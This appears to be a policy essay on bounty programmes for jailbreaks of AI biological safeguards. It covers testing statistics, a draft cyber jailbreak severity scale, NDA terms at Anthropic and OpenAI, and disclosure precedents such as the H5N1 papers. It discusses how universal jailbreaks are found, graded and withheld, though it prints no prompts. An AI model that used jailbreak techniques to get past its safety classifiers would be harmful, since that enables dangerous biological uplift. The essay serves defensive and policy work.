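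Cunningham and colleagues describe the production system as the most robust of the four. It had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, at 0.005 per thousand queries against 0.019 for the oldest system, but that rate is based on a single discovery in 198,000 queries. If discoveries are random and independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the oldest system's rate. The production system may well be better, but these numbers alone are not enough to establish that.

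In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on a majority of the target questions. The single high-risk vulnerability in the production system passed at least six of the eight, so it arguably meets that definition. When they say that nobody found a universal jailbreak, they are using a stricter test that requires all eight.

### A severity scale for cyber security

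Developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. A score on one company's private question set means little to anyone else. In summer 2026, when Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5, it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it was developing with industry partners.

A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain means uplift, and breadth means universality, counted in targets or attack tasks. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, so a public jailbreak gets the maximum score and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero.

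The grader adds up the scores to find the band, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders may never lower the calculated band, but they may raise it, for example if a single output is severe enough to need its own response, if the developer has no quick remedy, or if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with others. A jailbreak with no capability gain is graded CJS-0, whatever its other qualities.

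Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool that many Java applications used. The flaw became public in December 2021 and scored 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale for software flaws (Beraud, 2024). In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell would have been serious then, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would provide no capability gain today and would be graded CJS-0.

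### How much of the scale carries over to biology

Discoverability carries over almost unchanged because it concerns the prompt more than the subject. A jailbreak scores zero on this axis if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so it may be rated more severe if she publishes it.

Breadth also applies well to biology, where a question set already measures it. But a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, so a narrow jailbreak that helps a trained biologist would score low here too, unless a grader used their discretion to raise the band.

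The capability gain criterion would need more rewriting. In the draft, it depends on whether the help is useful to experts and not only to novices, while Sharma and colleagues are most concerned about novices, who cannot check an answer for themselves. A jailbreak that taught a beginner what virologists already know might score low on the cyber scale, even though Sharma and colleagues want the classifiers to stop it.

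The reasoning behind the Log4Shell example is also less reassuring in biology. If a dangerous laboratory method became public, the capability gain from a jailbreak that revealed it would also fall to zero, but unlike Log4Shell, the method might have no patch. That score would be accurate, but a reader could easily mistake it for a sign that the danger had passed.

Ease of weaponization carries over least well to biology. A model can write and even run much of a cyberattack, whereas most of the work on a biological weapon takes place in a laboratory. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory work, some with help from mid-2025 models. The trial found no significant benefit overall, although there were signs of one on individual steps. So many people in both groups failed to finish that a real difference would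 have been hard to detect. A biological scale could keep the part of this axis that concerns skill with language models, but it would have to assess the laboratory work separately.

### BioTIER as a starting point

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling on developers to work on severity scales for catastrophic risks other than cyber security. They suggested a public rubric could draw on BioTIER, a benchmark that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published in July.

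BioTIER has 542 questions, written by 15 specialists with doctorates. Marshall and colleagues sort them by who should get an answer. Models should refuse to answer 249 of them for any general user, because the answers could contribute to a catastrophe. Another 149 concern research with potential for misuse, which models should discuss only with verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some are close to the boundary with harmful questions, and models should always answer them. Each question is also labeled with the presumed skill of the person asking, which could help a grader separate help for novices from help for experts.

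This would settle which questions are serious, a large part of what a private question set is now used to decide, but not how to mark the answers, because BioTIER measures only whether a model refuses a direct request. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists jailbreak tests and scoring of answer quality as future work. The categories are public, but only developers and verified biosecurity researchers can request the questions. A bounty could use the same arrangement.

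BioTIER's results are also relevant to capability gain. SecureBio tested 52 models and found that even the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions. It puts open-weight models only about four months behind closed ones in capability. If an open-weight model will answer the same question equally well, an attacker gains very little by breaking into a closed one. A developer could then correctly give a jailbreak a low score for capability gain, even though the public was no safer.

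### What it means when testers find nothing

Developers often cite the absence of a universal jailbreak as evidence that their safeguards work. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking its safeguards in a bounty and found no universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek.

Suppose testers discover universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of *r* per hour, and each hour is independent. The probability of finding none in 1,000 hours is then e^(−1000*r*), which equals 5 per cent when *r* is about 3/1,000, or one jailbreak every 333 hours. Finding none in 1,000 hours therefore rules out only rates higher than this, at 95 per cent confidence. The true rate may be far lower, even zero. For one person working 40 hours a week, 333 hours is about two months. To lower the limit to one jailbreak in 10,000 hours, testers would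 need to find nothing in about 30,000 hours.

Real testing does not meet these assumptions. A tester's hundredth hour builds on the ninety-nine before it, so hours are not interchangeable. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the only attack that passed all eight questions against the second system took its finder 100 hours. Active testers in the first bounty averaged about 26 hours each. Forty people sharing a thousand hours might therefore miss a jailbreak that one person would find in three weeks of work.

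Testers also vary in skill. Those in the bounty found no universal jailbreak in the third system, but Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the bounty found some in the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is probably the best evidence against relying on a count of hours, which doesn't measure how good the testers are.

The safeguards also change over time. SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30 per cent within three months, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less strict. An old null result may therefore not apply to the current system. Because Fable 5's safeguards cover cyber security as well as biology and chemistry, testers may have spent only some of the 1,000 hours on biology.

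Some of these differences make the test harder on the safeguard than a real attack would be. In the first bounty, Anthropic told testers how the system worked and which of their answers had passed. A novice attacker would have to try an answer in a laboratory to find out whether it was right. Novices could therefore succeed much less often than a bounty suggests, although a skilled group with time and automated tools might do better than the testers.

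A different standard can also give a very different result. 0DIN, a company that pays for reports of AI flaws and sells a security scanner, ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks against Fable 5 on the day of release. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 worked, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall does not say whether any of the 11 would produce detailed answers to a range of biological questions, so the count is compatible with Anthropic's null result. Both results suggest that Fable 5 was harder to jailbreak than its predecessors, but Hall's count shows more clearly that people could still jailbreak it.

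### Should developers mark their own work?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade jailbreaks against rubrics that outsiders cannot see, and have a reason to understate their severity. Companies like to boast that their models have withstood outside testing, so admitting that someone found a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, and he and Barton-Cooper say that developers dispute the severity of even FAR.AI's findings. Participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties have no independent body to appeal to. Outsiders face a similar problem when they publish. Shortly after Fable 5's release, someone publicly claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic disputed the claim, and there was no neutral grader to settle it.

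Anthropic's record is mixed. It excluded the report that exploited its installation error, and its claims about universal jailbreaks rely on a strict definition. But its researchers published the four attacks that passed every question against the oldest system, and disclosed that outside experts had broken a system that survived its bounty. It also paid participants in the demonstration who had not won a prize. A company that only wanted to hide failures would not have done these things. OpenAI has published too little about its biological bounty for a similar assessment.

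It makes sense to keep part of the rubric secret because a rubric for a dangerous question lists the points that a good answer must contain, so publishing it would give away much of the answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), which came out of discussions among AI developers, similarly proposes that developers share information about biological evaluations more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so will not create a hazard.

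The evidence is weaker for another argument for secrecy, which is that testers would exploit a rubric they could see. Testers in the first bounty exploited the grading without seeing the rubrics. Anthropic later gave participants some older questions with their rubrics, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the quality of submissions improved.

These arguments do not apply to the general standard, because a developer can publish the pass mark, the number of questions and the rule for deciding whether a bypass is universal without helping anyone make a weapon. Anthropic has done so for its research bounties, and its draft cyber scale is public. However, applicants cannot tell from its current biological terms whether the same marks still apply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for enough detail that a specialist could determine whether a report meets the standard. In biology, that specialist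 might also need to see the confidential rubric for each question.

Publishing a standard would not remove the conflict of interest, because the developer would still apply it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore also propose that an independent expert hear appeals. The developer would need senior managers' approval to overrule the expert, and would include those decisions in its published statistics. Independent appeals seem the more important reform for biology, because the expert could check the grading against the secret rubric without making the rubric public. At least one more person would read the dangerous answers in an appeal, but organisations that could do this work already exist. SecureBio, for example, has assessed several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, for biological risk before their release.

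## What researchers may keep, share and publish under programme terms

A tester who thinks a developer has graded her report unfairly cannot dispute the grade publicly, because she signed an NDA to join the programme. Anthropic and OpenAI publish short summaries of what their agreements forbid, but their public programme pages do not include the agreements themselves, so outsiders can compare only the summaries. The full agreements could be stricter, or they could contain exceptions and an end date that the summaries leave out.

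### Anthropic's biological programme

The terms Anthropic published in March 2026 let participants say publicly that the programme exists and that they are taking part in it. Participants need express permission to disclose jailbreaks, the question set, details of the classifiers and other safeguards, information about the models under test, the names of other participants, or any other information related to the programme.

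That last item turns the list into a general ban with two exceptions. A participant can put the programme on her CV, but apparently can't add that she won a bounty or that Anthropic rejected her report. This makes it harder for her to build the track record that other developers ask for. She also can't say that she attacked the classifiers for a hundred hours and failed, although that would be useful evidence in Anthropic's favour.

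The ban covers all jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", and the public terms set no end date. A software embargo, by contrast, normally ends with a fix or on a set date. Only Anthropic's consent can lift the ban, and the terms do not specify who decides, how long the decision may take, or what would justify a refusal.

A participant in the biological programme who found that a jailbreak worked again after Anthropic had marked it as resolved could tell only Anthropic. Another researcher was evidently free to complain about this in public. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an automated summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, relays his claim that Anthropic marked his jailbreaks as resolved and that one of them later worked again with exactly the same prompts. The claim is unconfirmed, the source is weak, and the dangerous answers it mentions are not biological.

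The terms are also unclear about which jailbreaks they cover. They forbid disclosure of "any" jailbreak outside the programme, without limiting the ban to those found while taking part. Read literally, this would cover a prompt that a participant discovered a year before joining, or one already public on social media. The second case is plausible because one of the programme's stated aims is to encourage people to report publicly available jailbreaks through a single legitimate channel. Confidentiality agreements commonly exclude information that is already public, and Anthropic's may too, but its summary does not mention such an exclusion.

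### OpenAI's biological programme

OpenAI has published even less. The page for its April 2026 round has one sentence on disclosure, which puts all prompts, completions (the text a model returns), findings and communications under the NDA. When OpenAI turned the round into a standing programme in July, it told applicants they would sign an NDA but did not repeat the list. The NDA probably still covers the same four items, since the programme grew out of the April round.

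"Findings" is the broadest of the four. It seems to cover a tester's general conclusion that the safeguards are weak, even if she gives no prompt or answer. "Communications" presumably includes OpenAI's replies, so she could not publish the message that rejected her report. OpenAI's sentence gives no end date, and neither page states whether participants may say that they took part. The pages give too little detail to show whether OpenAI's agreement is stricter or looser than Anthropic's.

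### Anthropic's rules for other kinds of flaw

Anthropic is considerably more open about flaws outside biology, for which it has two separate sets of rules.

The first applies to cyber jailbreaks, which get a model to help with cyberattacks. At the start of July 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would open a HackerOne channel for these jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic later announced that it had. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, but Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Researchers may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and the rules explicitly allow them to report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

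The second is the ordinary security policy, which covers technical flaws in Anthropic's websites, applications and other systems. Its two versions, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (last updated in February 2025) and the rules of its security bounty (dated 7 May 2026), have very similar wording. On 7 May 2026, Anthropic (2026) closed an older disclosure programme on HackerOne and directed its users to the bounty.

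In both versions, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it also tells them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw to a third party or the public until it confirms in writing that they may. Its own text sets no deadline for that confirmation, so a slow answer could delay publication for a long time. The bounty rules also tell researchers to follow HackerOne's disclosure guidelines, which might limit the delay. Anthropic's principles for disclosing flaws it finds in other companies' software do set timelines, but it notes that they do not generally apply to reports it receives from outsiders.

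Neither version of Anthropic's security policy covers jailbreaks, which the company invites people to report by email instead. A researcher who finds a biological jailbreak therefore can't safely rely on the policy's promise to support publication.

| Rules | Who may submit | Payment | NDA | Publication after a fix | Reporting to other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological programme (March 2026) | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Required | Only with Anthropic's express consent | No exception in the public terms |
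| OpenAI's biological programme (April and July 2026) | Accepted applicants | Up to $50,000 | Required | No exception in the public terms | No exception in the public terms |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak channel (July 2026) | Anyone | None | None | Yes, once the timing is agreed | Yes |
| Anthropic's security policy and bounty (May 2026) | Anyone not subject to sanctions | Bounties for eligible flaws | None mentioned | Yes, after written confirmation | Yes, in separate reports |

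### Who may keep the dangerous answers

A researcher who discloses nothing may still have hazardous text saved in her files. Disclosure rules do not address the risk that she leaks it by accident, for example by losing a laptop or syncing screenshots to a shared account.

Anthropic's security policy forbids researchers to "exfiltrate, download, or otherwise retain" any data they collect. They must also go no further than they need to prove the flaw, and tell Anthropic if they see anyone's data by accident. The ban on keeping data makes sense for a flaw that exposes customers' files, but it fits jailbreaks poorly. In a jailbreak, the model writes the dangerous answer for the tester rather than exposing someone else's data, and the tester usually needs to save that answer to prove that the jailbreak works.

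The public terms of the biological programme have no equivalent rule. They forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks but leave open whether participants may keep copies of the harmful answers, how to store them, and when to delete them. OpenAI's public pages do not cover this either. The signed NDAs may well do so, since confidentiality agreements often require people to return or destroy material at the end. But such clauses usually cover information the company has handed over, such as the question set, and might not clearly apply to text that a tester got out of the model herself.

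Testers have good reasons to keep copies. If Anthropic tells a participant that the answers she submitted were too vague to earn a bounty, those answers are her evidence. She may also want to check later whether the fix works, though for that she needs only the prompt. A sensible rule could therefore treat answers and prompts differently. The developer would hold the answers until any payment dispute is over, and the tester would delete her own copies of them soon after submitting them. The developer would have to trust her to do so, because it can't inspect her devices.

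Anthropic has given itself much wider rights than it gives participants. It may use, store, share and publish everything they submit, indefinitely, for safety research, model development and related purposes. This permission covers data submitted to Anthropic's "products and services" in connection with the programme, so it presumably includes every prompt a participant types into Claude while testing, even those that fail.

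Some of this is reasonable, because developers train classifiers on examples of attacks, and a jailbreak from 2026 may still be a useful example several years later. But the clause allows much more than training. It does not limit who may receive the data, and it makes no exception for hazardous answers. Anthropic would have good reason not to publish those answers, but the terms leave that to its judgement. Anthropic also owes the participant nothing further, so the public terms do not entitle her to credit if her jailbreak appears in a paper. The security policy is narrower. It lets Anthropic use a report to address vulnerabilities, and Anthropic promises to credit researchers in anything it publishes if they agree to be named.

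Anthropic may therefore publish a participant's jailbreak whenever it chooses, but the participant needs Anthropic's consent to publish it. When Anthropic's researchers described successful attacks from its bounties in their papers, they decided what to include, and the participants who found the attacks could not publicly correct or add to the account without permission.

### One jailbreak that works on three developers' models

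Suppose a researcher has joined both Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological bounty programmes. She finds a prompt that gets Claude to answer dangerous biological questions, then discovers that it also works on OpenAI's model and Google's Gemini. Google has no biological bounty, so she has signed no agreement with Google.

On the first day she reports the prompt to Anthropic. OpenAI is outside Anthropic's programme, so if she reads the public terms literally she needs Anthropic's consent before she sends OpenAI the same prompt. If she goes to OpenAI first, she has the same problem in reverse, because the prompt then falls under OpenAI's NDA. She could argue that she is only telling each company about a flaw in its own model. This seems a reasonable reading, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the point legally ambiguous, and a cautious person might ask both companies for permission and wait.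 Meanwhile Google does not know that its model has the flaw. (Whether an NDA can lawfully stop her from telling a government is a separate question.)

Three weeks later, Anthropic blocks the prompt. Even then, the researcher may say publicly only that the programme exists and that she takes part in it. She is also not allowed to warn Google, even though Gemini still answers the questions.

After a year, her position under both companies' public terms is the same. Anthropic may have trained its classifiers on her prompt and described it in a paper. If Google has not found the flaw on its own, her silence leaves the public exposed to a danger Google could have reduced. She can speak only if the companies consent or the signed agreements contain an exception or an end date.

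The outcome would be quite different if her jailbreak helped with cyberattacks and worked on Fable 5. Under Anthropic's open channel, she could report it to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the same day, though she would need to check the other two developers' terms first. Anthropic would not pay her. After the fix, she would agree a date and publish, and a year later her findings would probably have been public for months. Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not mention a final deadline in the channel's rules, so Anthropic might still be able to prolong the discussion about the date. But she would not have signed an NDA, so publishing without an agreed date would carry less legal risk.

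An ordinary software flaw in a component that all three companies use would come under Anthropic's security policy. In that policy, Anthropic asks the researcher to send each affected company a separate report, which she could do on the first day. The policy also forbids her to tell third parties about the flaw in Anthropic's systems before she has written confirmation. Together, these rules probably mean that she may tell Google about the flaw in Google's product but should not mention Anthropic. After a fix, she could publish once Anthropic confirmed. If Anthropic had not confirmed a year later, she would still be expected to wait under the policy.

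### The objections to the NDAs

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that an NDA addresses a real danger, since someone could use a jailbreak to cause serious harm if it became public before it was fixed. But they object that the biological NDAs go much further than this danger requires. They point out that software embargoes traditionally lasted a few months and that researchers could still warn other affected companies privately. They argue that indefinite silence protects AI companies' reputations more than it protects the public, and that it leaves policymakers unable to judge how serious the risk of misuse is or how quickly companies respond.

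They also suspect that outside pressure, more than the size of the risk, explains why Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks. They point to the US government's suspension of access to Fable 5, which gave Anthropic a strong incentive to show that it could handle reports well. The timing supports this explanation. However, Anthropic might also believe that biological jailbreaks are more dangerous to discuss, in which case it would have kept the stricter terms for biology even without pressure over cyber security.

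Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty. She thinks it makes no sense for researchers to agree to stay silent in return for the chance to report a company's faults, with no guarantee of payment. Her objection is strong for someone who already has a jailbreak and wants to report it. It is weaker for people who join a programme to look for one, because Anthropic gives them a confidential question set and free access to a model, and it can reasonably ask them to keep the questions secret. But an agreement could protect the questions without covering everything testers discover themselves.

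Independent jailbreakers have made similar complaints on Hacker News, a technology forum, where reactions to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 round were largely critical. Some users objected that participants who sign the NDA have no recourse if OpenAI rejects their submission. This seems right, and the NDA is particularly hard to defend when OpenAI rejects a jailbreak as too weak to matter, because there is then less reason to keep it secret. The case for secrecy remains as strong when a jailbreak is rejected as a duplicate, but the public terms do not distinguish between the two.

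It is hard to know how many capable people the NDAs drive away. The forum comments that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite show that some people dislike the terms, but only the companies know how many accepted applicants refuse to sign.

Forum users also complained that people outside the programme have no responsible way to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave likewise write that researchers who are not in a bounty have nowhere to safely disclose a CBRN jailbreak directly to developers. This is somewhat overstated for Claude, because Anthropic's March help page, *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), links to a form where outsiders can submit universal jailbreaks related to biological threats. The page doesn't mention an NDA, payment or publication, so outsiders can't tell from it what they may do with their findings after submitting them.

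### The case for lasting secrecy

When researchers publish a software flaw, its users learn that they need to install a patch or change a setting. Anthropic writes that defenders gain more from such reports than attackers do. But users of Claude or ChatGPT have nothing to install, because only the developer can repair the safeguard, and the developer already has the report. Other developers could also use the exact prompt, but the researcher could send it to them privately if the terms allowed it. Publishing the prompt would mainly help attackers, along with some researchers who study safeguards.

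A fix is also not a reliable sign that publication is safe. A variant of the blocked prompt may still work, and a published description would show attackers where to start looking for one. Attackers could also try the original prompt on other models whose developers haven't heard of it, or on downloaded models that nobody can repair.

Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks partly supports this concern, because publication can raise a jailbreak's score. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that a draft from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also factors in how easy a jailbreak is to discover. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft in the meantime.

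Many testers know too little biology to tell which details of an answer are hazardous, and a blanket ban also means they don't have to decide. Exceptions would require someone to make that decision in each case, and a mistake would be hard to undo once the text was online.

These are good reasons to keep the answers, the question set and the exact prompts secret, possibly forever. They are much weaker reasons to hide that a tester found a universal jailbreak in March and that the developer took forty days to block it. Publishing those facts would teach policymakers something about how well one company responds to reports, and would tell attackers very little, because AISI has already announced that it could bypass every system it examined.

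The NDA binds only testers who agreed to cooperate, so anyone who independently finds a jailbreak that combines public techniques may post it. This weakens the case for keeping the general method secret for many years, though perhaps not the case for keeping it secret until several developers have had time to respond.

### A narrower agreement

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping the NDAs for harmful answers and full prompts, but letting researchers describe their work "at a high level" after a fix or at the end of a responsible disclosure period. They also want exceptions that let researchers inform government institutions and report a jailbreak to other developers whose models it affects.

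Under such an agreement, the researcher in the example could have warned Google on the first day. She could also have published a general account once the disclosure period ran out, even if some developers had not finished their repairs. If publication depended only on a fix, a developer could prevent it by never declaring the flaw fixed.

The proposal doesn't specify the length of the disclosure period or define "at a high level". The definition matters because a skilled reader might be able to rebuild a prompt from a good description of the method. Developers would probably insist on seeing the text before publication, which seems reasonable if they have a fixed number of days to respond and may object only to hazardous details. Without those limits, the review would in effect restore the consent requirement. The proposal also doesn't cover the copies that testers keep, so a revised agreement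 would need a separate rule on storing and deleting them.

Anthropic could add one of the exceptions to its biological terms by adapting a sentence from its security policy, in which it promises to "never attempt to restrict" reports of similar flaws to other organisations. But the exception works properly only if all the developers involved adopt it. If OpenAI's NDA stayed as broad as it appears to be, a researcher in both programmes could report an Anthropic finding to OpenAI but might not be able to report an OpenAI finding to Anthropic.

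Shared wording would therefore help. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, observe that researchers often report a flaw to only one developer when it affects others too. They present a 34-author paper that offers legal language developers can adopt to protect good-faith research. That purpose is wider than narrowing an NDA, but the same approach could give the programmes compatible exceptions. A clearing house that passed reports between developers would also need such exceptions, because testers would have to be allowed to send it their reports.

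An organisation that tests models can also publish its own disclosure rules before it deals with any developer. Transluce, an independent evaluator, commits in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to give developers advance notice of the most serious safeguard flaws, including universal jailbreaks and severe weaknesses related to biological capabilities, while preserving its freedom to publish research. It designed the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard that requires evaluators to have published rules of this kind. An evaluator with such a policy has a clear reason to refuse an NDA that would silence it indefinitely, and a developer that wants its help may have to negotiate. An individual who applies to a bounty has much less bargaining power and will probably have to sign the standard agreement or not take part.

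## How much of a dangerous finding to publish, and when

Even a tester with a permissive disclosure agreement would have to decide what she could responsibly publish. Philosophers and biosecurity researchers studied this question years before anyone offered a bounty for a biological jailbreak, and biologists have faced it in practice with findings that may have been more dangerous.

### How true information does harm

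*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several ways true information can create risk. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a capable person may be able to work out the specifics alone. Sometimes learning that something can be done is enough. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because pointing out a promising option saves someone who wants to do harm from searching through many others.

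Esvelt (2018) gives the example of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*. Researchers published how they had assembled the virus, and the media then explained the implications to people who would never have read the paper.

A jailbreak report can create each of these hazards. The model's answers and the exact prompt are data hazards, and a description of the method is an idea hazard. The news that a particular model will help with pathogens is an attention hazard, even without details.

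Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the information is valuable. For example, a developer that publicly fights to stop one tester from publishing signals that her finding is worth having. This counts slightly in favour of blanket NDAs, which apply to every finding and so reveal nothing about any single one.

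In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue against treating disclosure as a choice of one point on a scale from open to secret, because both openness and secrecy can backfire. In their account, when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that such weapons must be useful and developed its own. Secrecy can leave defenders unprepared and well-meaning scientists liable to repeat a dangerous experiment by accident. Lewis and colleagues suggest asking how much a disclosure would help good and bad actors, then disclosing in whatever way puts the bad ones at the greatest relative disadvantage.

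How much to publish depends on who the bad actors are. If they are few and highly skilled, they probably already know any fact that is easy to discover, so publishing it mostly helps everyone else. But publishing the same fact to many unskilled bad actors may give most of them something they could not have found alone.

The argument that somebody else will soon find the same flaw is a weaker reason to publish a jailbreak of a biological safeguard than to publish a software flaw that professional criminals are already looking for. It is one of the main arguments against long embargoes on jailbreaks, but biological safeguards are meant largely to stop novices, and a hobbyist who enjoys jailbreaking may assemble in an afternoon what a novice could not. Rediscovery still matters, because the hobbyist might post the jailbreak.

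### Five things a tester could publish

A tester can release the parts of her report separately instead of publishing all or none of it, and each part benefits different people.

| What she publishes | Who gains, apart from attackers | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| That a universal jailbreak exists for a named model | Customers and governments, who learn that the safeguard can fail | A reason to try that model first |
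| How long it took to find and to fix | Anyone comparing developers | An idea of how much work to expect |
| The general method | Researchers who study safeguards, and other developers | A start on a new prompt |
| The exact prompt | Other developers, who can test it at once | A working tool until every affected developer blocks it |
| The harmful answers | Almost nobody, except a biologist checking the grade | Information that a fix to the model does not make less useful |

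The jailbreak prompt and the model's answers can go privately to the few people who need them. But the news that a jailbreak exists is also meant for customers and voters, who can only be told publicly.

Publishing how long it took to find a jailbreak can do harm. Attackers are more likely to try if they read that someone needed only ten minutes, though a hundred hours may discourage them. The tester should probably hold back a figure like that until the developer has blocked the jailbreak. The time to fix is much less of a problem because it only becomes known after the fix.

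The attack method is the hardest part of a finding to decide how much to publish, because a description can range from a single phrase to full instructions. A phrase may be enough for a safeguard researcher to test for the attack, and it would give a novice little help.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, sorts information from biological evaluations into three tiers. It says developers can publish general methods, high-level results and limitations. They should share detailed threat models and analysis only with trusted parties, such as government agencies, other developers and researchers. They should share specific vulnerabilities only with those who need to act on them, until someone patches the flaw or a preset period passes. The Forum gives twelve months as an example of such a period.

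The Forum's guidance is stricter than Project Zero's practice of giving early public notice of software flaws, because even the fact that some unnamed model is exploitable goes only to trusted networks at first. But the guidance provides for wider sharing eventually, and the public terms of the two companies' biological bounties do not. The companies are not breaking a promise, since the Forum was writing about evaluations, not bounties, and called its tiers preliminary. But they do seem to accept in principle that this kind of secrecy can end.

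### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

In September 2011, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center, told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu contagious among mammals in the laboratory. The natural virus was often lethal to people but did not spread reliably between them. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion through a different kind of experiment. The US government had funded the work.

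The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed the papers. It was willing to see the conclusions published but objected to the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Lewis and colleagues describe this as a recommendation against publishing the papers. The board changed its advice in March 2012, after the scientists had revised the papers, and both appeared in full later that year.

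Meanwhile, there was a moratorium on influenza research of this type. The US and Dutch governments, the World Health Organization and professional societies held meetings about what to do, and the Dutch government tried to apply export controls to the work. The moratorium was later mostly lifted, and new policies required officials to vet such proposals before funding them.

Opponents of publication feared that the sequences of the modified viruses would make it much easier for a malicious person to create a damaging strain. Many also thought the scientists should never have done the work. Supporters replied that health agencies needed to know which genetic changes to look for in wild birds, especially since all the changes already existed separately in natural strains.

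The stakes for surveillance were high. Lewis and colleagues cite 860 confirmed human cases and 454 deaths since 2003. They give the death rate as 58 per cent, although these counts work out to 53 per cent. Mild cases may have gone unnoticed, so the true rate could be much lower. But the 1918 pandemic killed at least 50 million people with a death rate of only about 2.5 per cent.

Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the bad actors. Publishing more helps people who would misuse the virus, but withholding information that scientists need to monitor it helps the natural virus. They consider the argument largely unresolved, and nothing since seems to have settled it, because a pandemic that surveillance prevented would leave no record.

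The dispute teaches more about when to decide what to publish. By the time the board gave its advice, the experiments were complete and the result had been presented at a conference. Removing the methods from the papers could have limited the data hazard, but the idea was already public, and anyone could learn from months of public argument which research governments feared most. Lewis and colleagues conclude that scientists and funders should consider such hazards before the work begins. In a bounty, this would mean agreeing before testing starts on what testers may publish.

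The case for publishing details was stronger for H5N1 than it is for jailbreaks. Laboratories in many countries monitor bird flu, and they needed to know which genetic changes to look for. Only a handful of companies can fix a jailbreak, and a tester could email all of them.

### How researchers published a gap in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for genes that encode dangerous toxins or come from dangerous pathogens. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested whether openly available AI tools could redesign a toxin so that this software would no longer recognise it. *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's summary of the work, dates their first internal report to 27 October 2023.

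Almost all the redesigned sequences passed through the screening. According to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT, the researchers took the paper to a workshop that month, where Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, told them they probably did not want to distribute it.

They spent the next ten months working in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers on a fix. Microsoft's feature article *The Paraphrase Project* describes how they consulted the company's security staff and borrowed a procedure from software emergency response. Jake Beal, who worked on the fix at the research company RTX BBN Technologies, asked whom they could safely tell. The group decided that anyone who could repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to be told. This test is also useful for jailbreaks, because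 telling such people adds little to what they could already do, and they may be able to help.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, almost two years after the first report. The team had generated about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The screening software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned versions. After the repair it still missed about 3 per cent. The team made none of the proteins, so it is unclear how many of the designs would have been harmful.

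The researchers therefore published once the repair was in wide use, even though a known gap remained. A similar standard would help with jailbreaks, which developers can rarely block completely.

Later work by the same group supports its choice to publish before running every test anyone could think of, because new tests kept coming up. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, the group tested four repaired screening tools on redesigned genes cut into short fragments. Two of the tools detected the fragments robustly without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before.

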